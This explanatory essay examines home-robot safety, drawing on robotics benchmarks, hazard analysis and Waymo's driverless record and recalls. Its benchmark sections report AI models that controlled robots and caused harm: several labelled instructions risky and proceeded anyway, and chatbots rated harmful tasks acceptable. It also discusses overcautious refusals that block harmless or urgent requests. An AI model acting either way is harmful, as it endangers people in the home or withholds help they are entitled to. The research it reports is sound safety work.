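Figure AI's test in 30 homes covered more households. According to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts in a blind evaluation. Without the company's large dataset of human behaviour, the same robot succeeded in only 9%, so the broad data accounted for most of its success. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, lists the chores as tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. Mistakes in these chores are unlikely to hurt anyone, so even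 a much higher score would be weak evidence of how safely the robot handles a hot pan.

### Do learned policies cope better with variety?

Defenders of learned policies can reply that these tests compare them with perfection rather than with programmed robots. A programmed robot would presumably have failed nearly all of Figure's 420 attempts, because nobody could have written rules for every bed and sofa. Rules also fail in situations their programmers did not foresee, as when two robot mowers failed to stop for a crawling child. A policy trained on thousands of people and rooms might recognise that child even if nobody had listed crawling as a hazard.

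Physical Intelligence had its π0.7 model fold shirts on a large two-armed robot whose training data included no laundry. The model succeeded 80% of the time. Ten of the company's most experienced human operators, also using that robot to fold shirts for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time. The model gripped the cloth from directly above instead of at an angle, which suited the bigger arms better. The robot therefore used a movement that nobody had demonstrated or reviewed for that task.

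The ability to adapt is also uneven. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) reports that π0.5 put named objects where they belonged in 95% of attempts on a real robot. It put a doll in a basket in all five attempts when the instruction named the doll, but failed all five when the instruction described it as something a child sleeps with. Two other robot systems in the same test nearly always succeeded, so this is a weakness of π0.5, not of AI-controlled robots in general.

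It is much less clear whether learned policies are also *safer* in unfamiliar situations. A programmer can make a robot stand still by default whenever no rule applies. A VLA generates a new batch of movements from whatever images and text it receives, and in Zhou and colleagues' tests it did so even when the instruction was gibberish. A learned policy could therefore fail less often than a programmed rule and still do more harm, if its failures involve more movement. To settle the question, researchers would need to compare what happens when each kind of robot fails, and none of these benchmarks does that.

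### Looking inside the network

Interpretability research offers another way to check a learned policy. Researchers study which patterns of activity inside a network correspond to which concepts, and how those patterns affect the output. If they could trace the path from a picture of a staircase to a command to stop, they would have something like the vacuum's rule.

Researchers have so far found parts of such paths. In 2025, the Physical AI Safety Institute's founders published what they describe as the first study of this kind on VLAs. They found that concepts from the original vision-language model remain after robot training and affect the robot's behaviour as well as its processing of the instruction. But they acknowledge that researchers still understand little about how these concepts combine with the robot's movement commands, the link that matters most for safety.

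The methods may not transfer well to robots, since researchers developed most of them for language models. The institute warns that many may not work on the separate action networks that some VLAs use. Public robot datasets are also small and narrow, which limits techniques that need many examples to pick out individual concepts.

To verify that a VLA stops at the stairs, researchers would have to find the pattern that represents a drop, then show that it appears at every kind of staircase and always makes the robot stop, regardless of its instructions. Current methods can help find the pattern, but they cannot establish that it always appears or always makes the robot stop. They may be more useful for finding faults. If researchers found that a policy was responding to the banister rather than the drop, its maker would know to fix it before selling the robot to someone whose staircase has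 no banister.

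## What new hazards appear when a robot takes any instruction?

A robot vacuum has a stair sensor because an engineer listed stairs as a hazard before the machine went on sale. The engineer could anticipate the hazards because the vacuum would only ever clean floors. When a robot takes spoken requests, its owner decides each day what it does, and a request that is harmless in one kitchen can be dangerous in another. General-purpose AI models can describe many household dangers, but in tests published up to November 2026, they often carried out dangerous requests anyway when they controlled the robot.

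### Listing the hazards of a fixed task

In *Building Safer Robots* (2012), Woodman, Winfield and colleagues analysed a robot that picks up an object and puts it down somewhere else. They broke the task into its simplest steps and examined each one using a set of keywords, which prompt questions such as what happens if the step comes too late or not at all. They rated each hazard by severity and frequency and sorted it into one of four classes, from intolerable to negligible. Any hazard in the two worst classes needed a safety requirement, and if that could not reduce the risk enough, the engineers had to redesign part of the robot.

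Asking about the robot's own steps tends to miss dangers from people and rooms. Woodman and colleagues therefore added a checklist, which they drew up by imagining a robot on a factory floor, in a restaurant and in a home. It includes rugs that make the wheels slip, open fires, children who climb on the robot and deaf people who may not hear spoken instructions.

For a robot vacuum, a shortened version of the finished list could look like this:

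| What the vacuum does | What could go wrong | Likely harm | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives across the floor | It bumps into someone's foot | Slight knock | Light body, low speed, bumper |
| Turns its brush and sucks up dirt | It pulls in the hair of someone lying down | Pain, lost hair | Weak brush motor that stops when it jams |
| Passes a staircase | It drives over the edge | Injury to someone below | Sensor that faces the floor |
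| Stops after a fault | Someone trips over it | Fall | Bright colour, warning sound |
| Charges | The battery overheats | Burns, house fire | Temperature sensor, charging cut-off |

The list is short because the vacuum only drives, cleans and charges. It is incomplete, since it leaves out the heat gun that a vacuum knocked over in Hawaii, but after each accident the maker can add the hazard and protect every later model.

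Woodman and colleagues were discussing personal robots whose tasks the engineers knew in advance, yet they acknowledged that no method could guarantee finding all the hazards. None of the systematic methods they examined would have identified, for example, the hazard of a user whose clothes were wet from the rain.

### Why nobody can finish the list for "clean the kitchen"

When an owner says "clean the kitchen", the robot works out the steps itself, so the maker cannot analyse them one by one before sale. For a rough count, suppose a kitchen holds 150 loose objects and the robot can use one object on another in ten ways, such as placing, pouring and wiping. That makes 10 × 150 × 149, or about 223,500 possible actions. If each of the two objects can be in either of two states, such as full or empty, and the room can contain nobody, an adult or a child, there are about 2.7 million cases. An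 engineer who spent one minute on each would need more than twenty years of full-time work to cover one kitchen.

Most of these actions are harmless or absurd. A sensible engineer would group similar ones together, but the same motion can be safe or dangerous depending on facts unrelated to how the arm moves. The following examples are adapted from cases in Tsai and colleagues and Sinha and colleagues.

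| Motion | Harmless if | Harmful if | What makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a cup over a laptop | The cup is empty | The cup is full | Contents |
| Putting a bowl in the microwave | The bowl is microwave-safe plastic | The bowl is metal | Material |
| Handing someone a whole blueberry | The person is an adult | The person is a one-year-old | Who is present |
| Wiping a chair with a cloth | The cloth is clean | The cloth still has paint on it | What happened earlier |

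*CAPSafe* (2026), a set of household test cases, similarly links each cause of harm to a robot action and to the object properties that determine whether the action is dangerous.

Some of these properties are invisible to the robot. A folded cloth can hide the paint, especially if a new request interrupted the robot's rinsing. Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot without a sense of smell cannot tell whether milk has gone off before serving it. A more intelligent model alone would not solve either problem, because the information isn't in the camera image. The robot would have to remember what happened, carry another sensor or ask someone.

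Whether something is a hazard can also depend on timing. *EMBGuard* (2026) describes IS-Bench, a set of 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 distinct risks, or about 2.4 per scenario. Some of its safety conditions must hold before every step, and others only when the chore is over. For example, a hob can stay on while soup heats but should be off at the end.

Owners also leave the most important conditions out of their instructions because any adult would know them. Sinha and colleagues note that nobody who asks a robot to clean the kitchen adds that it must not mix bleach with ammonia. A maker can reduce the number of these unstated conditions by declaring which chores the robot is for, but that only helps if the robot declines other chores.

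### Physical and semantic safety

Sinha and colleagues distinguish physical safety, which depends on someone specifying the unsafe physical states, from semantic safety. Semantic safety means avoiding harm that depends on what objects and situations mean, such as the harm from serving peanuts to someone with an allergy.

A blanket on a space heater and a blanket on a stool can have nearly the same shape and position. To tell the two cases apart, an engineer would need to describe the heater's purpose, whether anyone might switch it on and how easily the blanket burns. Mathematical methods for physical safety require a fixed set of variables, and nobody has found one that covers all such facts. Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every semantic constraint.

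They treat the distinction between semantic and physical hazards as a spectrum, because a semantic mistake still ends in physical harm and some physical dangers also depend on context. A hazard's place on the spectrum depends on how much the robot must know about the situation and how long the harm takes to follow. A blow from a robot's arm causes harm within milliseconds, and recognising the danger requires almost no context. A blanket on a heater may cause no harm until the evening, and medicine within a child's reach may cause none for days.

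When an action causes harm only after a long delay, the robot doesn't get the feedback it would get from a collision. An arm that hits someone can sense the resistance and reverse, but a robot that has left a blanket on a heater senses nothing unusual and may be in another room when the fire starts.

### A lamp, a cord and a glass pitcher

Tsai and colleagues describe an intermediate case. Someone asks a robot to move a desk lamp, but the lamp's cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot plans a path that keeps its arm and the lamp well away from the pitcher, and follows it exactly. The cord tightens and pulls the pitcher off the table, although the robot never touches the pitcher.

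Low power gives no protection here. If the pitcher and its water weigh 2.5 kg, a push of about 7 N can slide it, which is too little to trigger a collision detector set at 20 N. Falling from a table 75 cm high, the pitcher would hit the floor, or a toddler sitting there, with about 18 J.

The motion planner also worked correctly. It kept the robot out of every state the engineers had defined as unsafe, but their definition covered only contact between the robot and the pitcher. They could add a rule about taut cords, but they would then have to think of tablecloths, phone chargers and the strap of a bag hanging on a chair.

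An engineer who investigates the broken pitcher needs to know which step failed. If the robot did not detect that the cord ran through the handle, its perception failed. If it detected this and pulled anyway, it failed either to predict the result or to act on the prediction. When the pitcher hides part of the cord, Tsai and colleagues want the robot to look from another side or ask the user before it moves the lamp.

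One proposed test uses pairs of scenes in which the request and the positions of the lamp and the pitcher stay the same, and only the route of the cord changes. A robot that moves the lamp the same way both times has ignored the cord, even if it breaks nothing in one of the scenes. The lamp example is a thought experiment, so it gives no failure rate, but other researchers have tested real robots with similar pairs.

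### Can AI models recognise the danger?

The simplest way to test a model's semantic safety is to describe a situation and ask the model about it. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), Azeem, Hundt and colleagues tested four chatbots this way, using versions available in December 2023. They told each chatbot that it controlled a robot with arms and asked it to rate a list of tasks, including 31 harmful ones such as theft and poisoning.

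HuggingChat rated ten of the harmful tasks as acceptable, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and Copilot one. The only task that all four accepted was taking away a disabled person's mobility aid without permission, which the prompt described as moving it into a corner. Moving a wheelchair into a corner is tidying up if nobody needs it, but it leaves an owner who does need it unable to move from where they are.

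The study also counted it as a failure when a chatbot rated a harmful task as feasible. That seems too strict, because a chatbot can correctly rate a theft as feasible without agreeing to carry it out. The study ran each condition only once, no robot moved, and the chatbots are now three years old, so the results are best read as a record of where the technology started.

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere then built much larger tests called ASIMOV, described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They used hospital injury reports and real-world images to generate 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. The best combination of a model and written safety rules agreed with people's judgements 84.3% of the time.

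*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second version with fewer but more carefully checked cases. In one, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's case in his mouth. The model has to pick the most likely injury from four options, rate its severity and judge whether a proposed action would make things better or worse.

Three leading models of September 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) named the right injury in 92.3% of the 319 written cases on average. They did less well as the questions came closer to what a robot has to do:

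- When the models judged the effect of an action, the best score was 74%. When they judged how severe the danger would be afterwards, it was 66%.
- On 287 short videos, Claude Opus 4.1 recognised risks 27 percentage points less often than in text, and GPT-5 did so 40 points less often.
- On 164 pictures, each with a rule about the robot's own limits, the models broke the rule between 38.6% and 75% of the time. One such rule said that the robot could not lift more than 20 kg, and the model had to point to objects it could safely handle.

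Smaller, faster models generally scored lower, which matters because a robot has little time to compute a response and may have to run its model on board. Models broke fewer rules when given more reasoning time or extra training. With only 200 training examples, Jindal and colleagues brought a robotics model's violation rate below those of all the leading models.

### The same skill in a safe and a dangerous scene

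A model that answers questions correctly may still do the wrong thing when it controls a robot arm. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this for VLAs by pairing each dangerous scene with a safe twin that required nearly the same movements. For example, the robot might place a power bank on a hob in the dangerous scene and on a tray in the safe one.

In many safety tests, a robot can look safe only because it is clumsy. It may drop the power bank on its way to the hob without having recognised any danger. The twins address this problem. If the same robot can put the power bank on the tray, clumsiness no longer explains why it doesn't put it on the hob.

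Chen and colleagues further trained four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of safe tasks only. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. In simulation, the π0 model eventually completed the task in 36% of safe trials and 33% of dangerous ones. In 61% of the dangerous trials, including many that ended without harm, it reached a point where harm was imminent.

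The researchers repeated the test with π0 on a real robot arm, using harmless substitutes for the dangerous objects and a soft mannequin for the baby. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the robot completed the task.

| Task | Safe version | Dangerous version | Dangerous version after refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handing an object to a baby | 89 | 82 | 0 |
| Inserting an object into a slot or a power outlet | 33 | 25 | 1 |
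| Discarding a cigarette | 37 | 33 | 0 |
| Mixing cleaning products | 29 | 17 | 1 |
| Discarding objects or valuables | 42 | 41 | 0 |
| Average | 46.0 | 39.6 | 0.4 |

If danger had no effect on the robot's behavior, the first two averages would be about equal. If the robot consistently avoided dangerous actions, the second would be close to zero. The result is much closer to the first case, and even some of the gap between the two averages may come from slightly harder movements in the dangerous versions.

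The training method in the last column appears to solve the problem. Chen and colleagues added examples in which the robot received a dangerous instruction, approached the workspace and then returned to its resting position. After this training, the robot completed almost none of the dangerous tasks, while its average on the safe tasks stayed about the same, at 47.4%.

However, the refusal examples covered the same kinds of scenarios as the test. Someone had to think of a dangerous object and a vulnerable person before the robot could learn to refuse that combination, so the method still depends on a list of hazards. In simulation, most of the remaining failures occurred when the safe and dangerous versions of a scenario looked alike, as when the robot handed an object to a baby. The robot may have learned what the training hazards looked like rather than why they were dangerous.

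### Recognising a hazard and then causing it

Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, compared current models' knowledge of hazards with their actions. They built 91 dangerous household scenes in simulation, based on housing and product safety standards and surveys about home insurance. In one scene, the model is told to close the microwave, but a cat is in the path of the door. Another 12 scenes involve similar actions with nothing at risk, to test whether models refuse needlessly.

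The tests covered eight vision-language-action models (VLAs) and twelve general-purpose models acting as agents. An agent receives camera images and chooses from a small set of commands, such as picking something up or placing it at a point in the image. It can also refuse the instruction. The simulator records whether a dangerous situation occurs, such as a tissue box resting on a lit burner.

In a separate test, the researchers showed each general-purpose model the same images and instructions and asked only whether carrying out the instructions would be risky. The table gives the results for six of the twelve models, in per cent. The last two columns separate scenes where only the image showed the danger from scenes where the original instruction stated it.

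| Model | Called the instruction risky | Refused because of the danger | Caused harm | Harm: danger only in the image | Harm: danger stated in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9 | 72.2 | 23.8 | 37.3 | 9.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 72.2 | 26.0 | 42.2 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9 | 59.3 | 31.1 | 46.1 | 24.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0 | 56.8 | 39.2 | 52.0 | 29.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6 | 12.8 | 63.4 | 83.3 | 42.0 |
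| Kimi K3 | 87.5 | 7.0 | 67.4 | 86.3 | 45.7 |

GPT-6 Luna labeled nearly every instruction risky, then caused harm in almost two-thirds of its trials. Across all twelve models, 37.4% of trials ended in harm. Even the two most careful models caused harm in about four out of ten scenes where the instruction sounded innocent, the kind a well-meaning owner is most likely to give.

The first column probably overstates how well the models recognize danger. The researchers asked about risk only in dangerous scenes, so a model that labeled every scene risky would have scored 100%. The question also prompts a model to look for danger, while an instruction to close the microwave does not.

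The agents' written comments support that explanation. In 48.7% of the harmful trials, the agent never mentioned the potential victim or the hazard. In another 26.2%, it mentioned them but gave no sign of seeing a danger, for example by using the baby as a landmark for where to put something. It saw a danger and went ahead anyway in only 16.3%, and misread the scene in 8.7%. The agents wrote these comments after each decision, so the comments are imperfect evidence of what led to it.

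In about two-thirds of its harmful trials, by contrast, Claude Fable 5.2 had identified a danger and tried to work around it. In one, it put medicine next to a baby, taking care not to touch the baby but not accounting for the danger that the baby might swallow the medicine.

Agents did worst overall on the poisoning scenes, which involve medicine and cleaning products. They refused the instruction in only 6.7% of them and produced the dangerous arrangement in 61.1%. The test counts a closed bottle next to a baby as harm even if nobody swallows anything, so the 61.1% measures how often a robot creates an opportunity for harm. The rate of actual poisoning would be much lower.

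When the researchers reminded the agent that the people and animals in the images were living beings, harm fell from 37.4% to 30.4%. Having the agent write a short explanation before acting made almost no difference, although longer reasoning had helped in Jindal and colleagues' picture test.

The VLAs almost never held back. π0.5 caused harm in only 19.0% of trials, mainly because it failed at most of the tasks. When Chang and colleagues trained it on demonstrations without any hazards, the figure rose to 34.6%. This agrees with *HazardArena*, which found that until a robot learns to recognise danger, improving its skills makes it more dangerous in these scenes. Part of the safety of today's VLAs therefore comes from their failures at tasks, which their makers are working hard to fix.

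Two features of the test limit how far its results apply to homes. First, none of the dangerous tasks had a safe way to finish, so an agent could pass only by refusing, whereas a sensible person would wait for the cat to move and then close the microwave. Second, every hazard was visible from the start, and the agents made 88% of their refusals before the arm moved, so it is unclear whether they would notice a cat that walked up halfway through the task.

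### Common sense and the cost of refusing

Defenders of these models can reply that earlier robots had no common sense. A robot programmed to close a microwave would close it on a cat unless an engineer had anticipated that case. Gemini 4 Argon refused 72% of the dangerous instructions even though nobody had written rules for them. The test scenes were also chosen because they were dangerous, so a harm rate of 24% does not mean that about a quarter of ordinary household requests would cause harm.

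This is a strong reply to anyone who would rather program a general-purpose robot by hand. It is a weaker argument that such robots are safe, because the model's common sense offsets part of a danger that the robot's new abilities create. A robot vacuum does not pose this danger because it cannot close a microwave.

A maker could set the robot to refuse whenever it has any doubt, but it would then refuse safe tasks too. Chen and colleagues used a separate AI model, Qwen3-VL-32B, to judge whether tasks were dangerous. It caught all the fire hazards but also flagged a third of the safe tasks in that category. It caught none of the hazards to property. Averaged over seven categories, it detected 77% of the dangerous tasks and wrongly flagged 10% of the safe ones.

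Suppose a household makes 30 requests a day and one in a thousand is dangerous. That is 10,950 requests a year, about 11 of them dangerous. At those average rates, the judge would stop eight of the 11 and also block about 1,100 harmless requests, or three a day. The owner would see some 130 false alarms for every dangerous request it stopped. This ratio depends heavily on how rare dangerous requests are, but it stays high as long as nearly all requests are harmless.

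An owner who has to argue with the robot three times a day will probably learn to ignore its warnings or look for a way to switch them off. A determined user can often talk a model out of a refusal, so refusals are a weak defence against someone who means harm. The robot could refer doubtful instructions to a remote operator instead, but Sinha and colleagues warn that too many requests for help can overwhelm the operator and cause delays.

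Azeem and colleagues count a wrongly refused task as safe, because the robot does nothing. That is reasonable when the task is washing dishes, but a robot might also refuse to bring an adrenaline injector to someone having a severe allergic reaction, because the injector contains a needle and a drug. If that person lives alone and cannot stand up, the refusal could be more dangerous than most of the mistakes in these tests.

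## Can a robot that lacks one of the three protections still be safe?

When a robot vacuum mistakes a black rug for a staircase, it stops and waits for its owner. The mistake harms nobody, and an engineer can reproduce it and change the rule that caused it. Low power limited the harm from mistakes like this, while explicit programming made them fairly rare and repeatable enough to fix. Routine tasks preserved both advantages, because a machine that stays on the floor rarely handles hot water and meets few situations that its engineers have not tested.

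A robot can lose one of these protections and still be safe if something else does the same job. Losing all three is much worse than the sum of the separate losses, because their effects multiply.

### Why the losses multiply

The harm to expect from a robot in a year is roughly

*H* = *n* × *p* × *s*

where *n* is the number of situations in which a mistake could hurt someone, *p* is the chance of a mistake in each one, and *s* is the average harm that a mistake does. Open-ended tasks raise *n*, strength raises *s*, and a policy that nobody can inspect will often raise *p*.

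Suppose one loss multiplies the harm by *a* and another multiplies it by *b*. The total increase, as a multiple of the original harm, is

*ab* − 1 = (*a* − 1) + (*b* − 1) + (*a* − 1)(*b* − 1)

The terms (*a* − 1) and (*b* − 1) are the increases each loss would cause alone. The product at the end is the extra harm that appears only when both losses happen together. If each of three losses multiplies the harm by ten, the separate increases add up to 27 times the original harm, but the combined increase is 999 times. If each loss doubles the harm, the separate increases add up to 3 times the original harm, and the combined increase is 7 times.

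Nobody has measured these multipliers for a home robot, and losing one protection also affects the others. A stronger robot gets more dangerous chores, so extra strength raises *n* as well as *s*. Makers of weak robots could also learn from thousands of harmless bumps, but each lesson from a strong robot may involve an injury.

However, a learned policy can lower *p*. If it recognises a crawling child that a hand-written rule would miss, *b* is less than 1 and partly offsets the other losses. So the multiplication is a reason to expect trouble from a robot that has lost all three protections, but it doesn't prove that the robot is dangerous.

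### Six machines compared

| Machine | Low power | Explicit programming | Routine task | What replaced the missing protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing is missing |
| Robot mower | No, because of its blade | Yes | Yes | Folding blades, collision and lift sensors |
| Factory arm working beside people | Only while its controller limits speed and force | Yes | Yes | Reliable safety functions, a planned workspace, trained adults |
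| Driverless car | No | Largely no | Yes | Checks on every planned path, maps, staged permits, crash reports, remote staff |
| Teleoperated home robot | Usually no | No, a person chooses the movements | No | The operator's judgement |
| Autonomous home humanoid | No | No | No | Soft covers, software limits and trained refusals, with little evidence from homes so far |

A robot that lacks one of the three protections needs a replacement for it, even if it has the other two. The security robot that knocked down a toddler in California had the other two, but it was heavy, and its sensors did not prevent the collision.

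The replacements also differ in how many things they depend on. A mower's folding blade works even if every sensor fails. The factory arm is safe only if its controller works and the employer keeps the workspace as planned. The driverless car also depends on a large company and a regulator, but it is the only machine in the table that is strong, runs largely on learned software and is already in wide public use.

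### How a driverless car makes up for two losses

A two-tonne car at 30 miles per hour has about 180,000 J of kinetic energy, nearly 400 times what a 60 kg humanoid releases when it falls. At 65 miles per hour it has about 840,000 J. Padding can't make a collision at either speed safe for a pedestrian, so the car's safety depends on avoiding the collision.

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, relies largely on learned models to drive its cars. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes one network that combines data from cameras, laser sensors and radar, and a slower vision-language model that interprets unusual scenes. Another network uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate a path for the car. A separate layer checks that path before the car follows it.

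Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that this layer checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks paths that break a limit or risk a collision. The layer also uses AI, so it does not fully restore explicit programming. But the car's networks also produce an explicit list of objects and a map of the lanes that the layer can check the path against. A VLA that turns images directly into arm movements doesn't have to produce such a list.

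Waymo argues that a single network that turns pixels into steering commands is too opaque to trust. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Waymo has a commercial reason to make this argument, since some of its rivals are betting on such networks. But its extra sensors and checks are expensive, which suggests that it believes the argument.

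The car's task also remains routine. A passenger can choose a destination but cannot ask the car to tow a caravan or cross a field, so Waymo can map the roads in advance and practise rare events in simulation.

Regulators can approve such a machine in stages. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that makers must test with a safety driver and then without one before they apply to deploy, and that light vehicles must cover 50,000 miles at each stage. Human drivers in Waymo's cities average about 265,000 miles per injury crash, so 50,000 miles without one is weak evidence of safety by itself. The stages mainly give engineers and officials a chance to catch obvious faults while the fleet is small.

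### Waymo's safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
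| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, while human drivers would have had about 93 over the same distance, a reduction of 93%. Front-to-rear crashes fell by less, 48%, perhaps because careful driving can do little to prevent being hit from behind.

The size of Waymo's advantage depends partly on how it counts human crashes. It raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74%. The human rate also includes crashes by drunk and tired drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be a tougher comparison.

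An independent check gives similar results. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. After removing duplicate reports and incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report, the researchers found 68% fewer crashes per mile than for human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

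Waymo has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately, and these figures exclude freeways because it has driven too few miles on them. In the Fortune article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Sataua (2026) also quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT. He cautions that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so today's cars may perform differently from those that drove many of the recorded miles.

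### The construction closures

Waymo's cars failed on the kind of road the figures don't cover. On 5 November 2026, three of them entered a section of US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, that was closed for construction. In a separate incident in San Francisco, one tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Sataua reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. Waymo says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

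The DMV had seen similar incidents in May. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past ramp closure signs. Waymo paused its freeway service, made changes and gradually resumed from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV cites these "recurring incursions" as the reason it considered the cars an imminent hazard. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo has since recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One recall concerns closed freeway lanes and the other, cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals.

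A closed lane is a semantic hazard. A path through it may break no physical limit, because the lane can be wide, smooth and empty. The car can detect that the path breaks a traffic rule only if it has interpreted the signs and cones as overriding the usual rule. An officer's raised hand requires the same kind of interpretation. In August, Waymo used police hand signals as its example of a scene that a vision-language model helps the car interpret. Three months later, it had to recall the fleet because the cars had misinterpreted those signals.

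The failures also show that a known fault can be harder to fix without explicit programming. Husqvarna could correct the charging rule in its mowers, but Waymo's problem with construction zones came back in November, even though its engineers had known about it since May and had enormous amounts of driving data.

The DMV could narrow the cars' task instead of taking them off the road altogether. They still give more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that only five of Waymo's 13 operating areas had freeway driving. A regulator or maker could similarly respond to a home robot's failures by barring it from the hob but letting it keep folding towels.

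### Does the comparison carry over to a home?

Waymo's record shows that a strong machine can be safe without being explicitly programmed. A home is also easier than a road in some respects. A home robot moves at walking pace, and when it encounters something confusing, it can usually pause without the risk of being hit from behind by traffic.

But a car only has to drive, and people have been writing rules for driving for a century. Barez (2026) points out in *AI robots can go rogue* that a kitchen has no equivalent of traffic laws, traffic lights and predictable road layouts. Waymo's checking layer can look up who has priority at a junction, but there is no agreed rule for whether a home robot may carry soup past a toddler, or how far from the edge of a counter it must leave a knife.

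Contact is an even bigger difference between cars and home robots. Alt and colleagues note that safety for autonomous vehicles centres on avoiding collisions, while most physical tasks require contact. A car's checking layer can reject any path that touches a person or another vehicle, but a layer that rejected all contact would stop a home robot from washing a cup or helping someone out of a chair. The home robot's layer would have to distinguish a hand that steadies an elbow from one that crushes it, and the two may differ by a few newtons and a few centimetres.

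Even with a good checking layer, nobody could yet produce a home version of Waymo's crash table, because housework has no agreed measure of exposure. Miles work well enough for driving when companies report them. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other driverless-car companies because they report their crashes but not their mileage.

Suppose two robots each injure someone once in 10,000 chores, but one takes 30 minutes per chore and the other takes 12. They are equally safe per chore, but the faster one injures people two and a half times as often per hour. Both measures would also make a robot look safer if it spent most of its time on low-risk chores such as folding towels. Waymo faces a similar problem because some streets are more dangerous than others, so it adjusts the human crash rates to match the areas where its cars drive. To do the same for housework, researchers would need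 to know how often people scald themselves per kettle poured, but hospitals record only the number of scalds.

Home robots would also be harder to withdraw quickly. Waymo runs its own fleet and could decide by itself to stop freeway rides across the country. Alt and colleagues warn that shutting down or reconfiguring robots already in use may require physical work in many separate homes. An owner who depends on a robot to get out of bed may have good reason to resist losing it suddenly.

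### A person at the controls

Teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, is the most direct way to replace the missing protections in a home. An operator doesn't need a specific rule to know not to close a microwave door on a cat. This makes the robot safer, because the AI models in the household tests often overlooked the victim or went ahead anyway.

However, a human operator does not make the robot weaker. If the video and commands take a total of 0.2 seconds to travel and the operator needs another 0.3 seconds to react, a robot hand moving at 1 m/s travels half a metre before the correction begins. The robot therefore still needs soft covers and low speeds near people. The operator also sees only what the cameras show, and may miss a child behind the robot. If the connection drops, a wheeled robot can brake and wait, but a two-legged one has to keep its balance without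 help.

Waymo's remote staff supply information about confusing scenes while the car keeps driving itself. One person can therefore support several cars, whereas a teleoperated robot needs a person's full attention the whole time it works. Makers of home robots have a strong incentive to move towards Waymo's arrangement, with an operator who mostly watches and occasionally steps in.

That middle stage could be less safe than it looks. IIHS warns that drivers who supervise partly automated cars struggle with the monotony, and that many trust the technology too much. Likewise, someone who has watched a robot fold a hundred towels correctly may not be alert when it reaches for a hot pan.

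A good safety record under teleoperation is also weak evidence that the robot's own policy is safe. Waymo counts only miles without a human driver, and IIHS likewise separated the 64 driverless crashes in its Waymo data from 25 that happened under supervision. Waymo adds that human supervisors may unconsciously resolve unusual situations that a machine has to learn to handle. A home-robot maker should therefore report unsupervised hours separately and list the chores the robot did in them. It could begin unsupervised work with towels and bed-making, where a mistake usually does little harm, and keep an operator in direct control when the robot handles anything hot, sharp or heavy.

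## Which protections hold when the learned policy is wrong?

Waymo's cars have a separate layer that checks each planned path before the car follows it. Similarly, people can stay safe around a home robot even when its learned policy is wrong, if a simpler mechanism limits what the policy can do. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) explains that roboticists add such layers even to controllers that perform well, because surroundings are unpredictable, sensors are imperfect and small errors can build up.

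They also describe a trade-off between covering many dangers weakly and covering a few strongly. The table roughly follows that trade-off, from protections at the top that depend on little besides the robot's body to protections at the bottom that depend on AI models that make mistakes.

| Protection | What has to work | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weak motors and soft covers | The hardware | A gentle push that tips over a kettle |
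| Collision detection | Force sensing and a controller that reacts | The first few milliseconds of a hard blow |
| Safety filter | Sensors that locate the hazard, a model of how the robot moves | Any danger that nobody has written as a limit |
| Backup controller | A monitor that switches in time | A change, such as a full cup, that makes the backup unsafe |
| Scene-reading filter | An AI model that recognises the danger, plus a safety filter | Dangers that the model overlooks or puts in the wrong place |
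| Safety training | The policy itself | Situations unlike those in training |

### Limits in the robot's body

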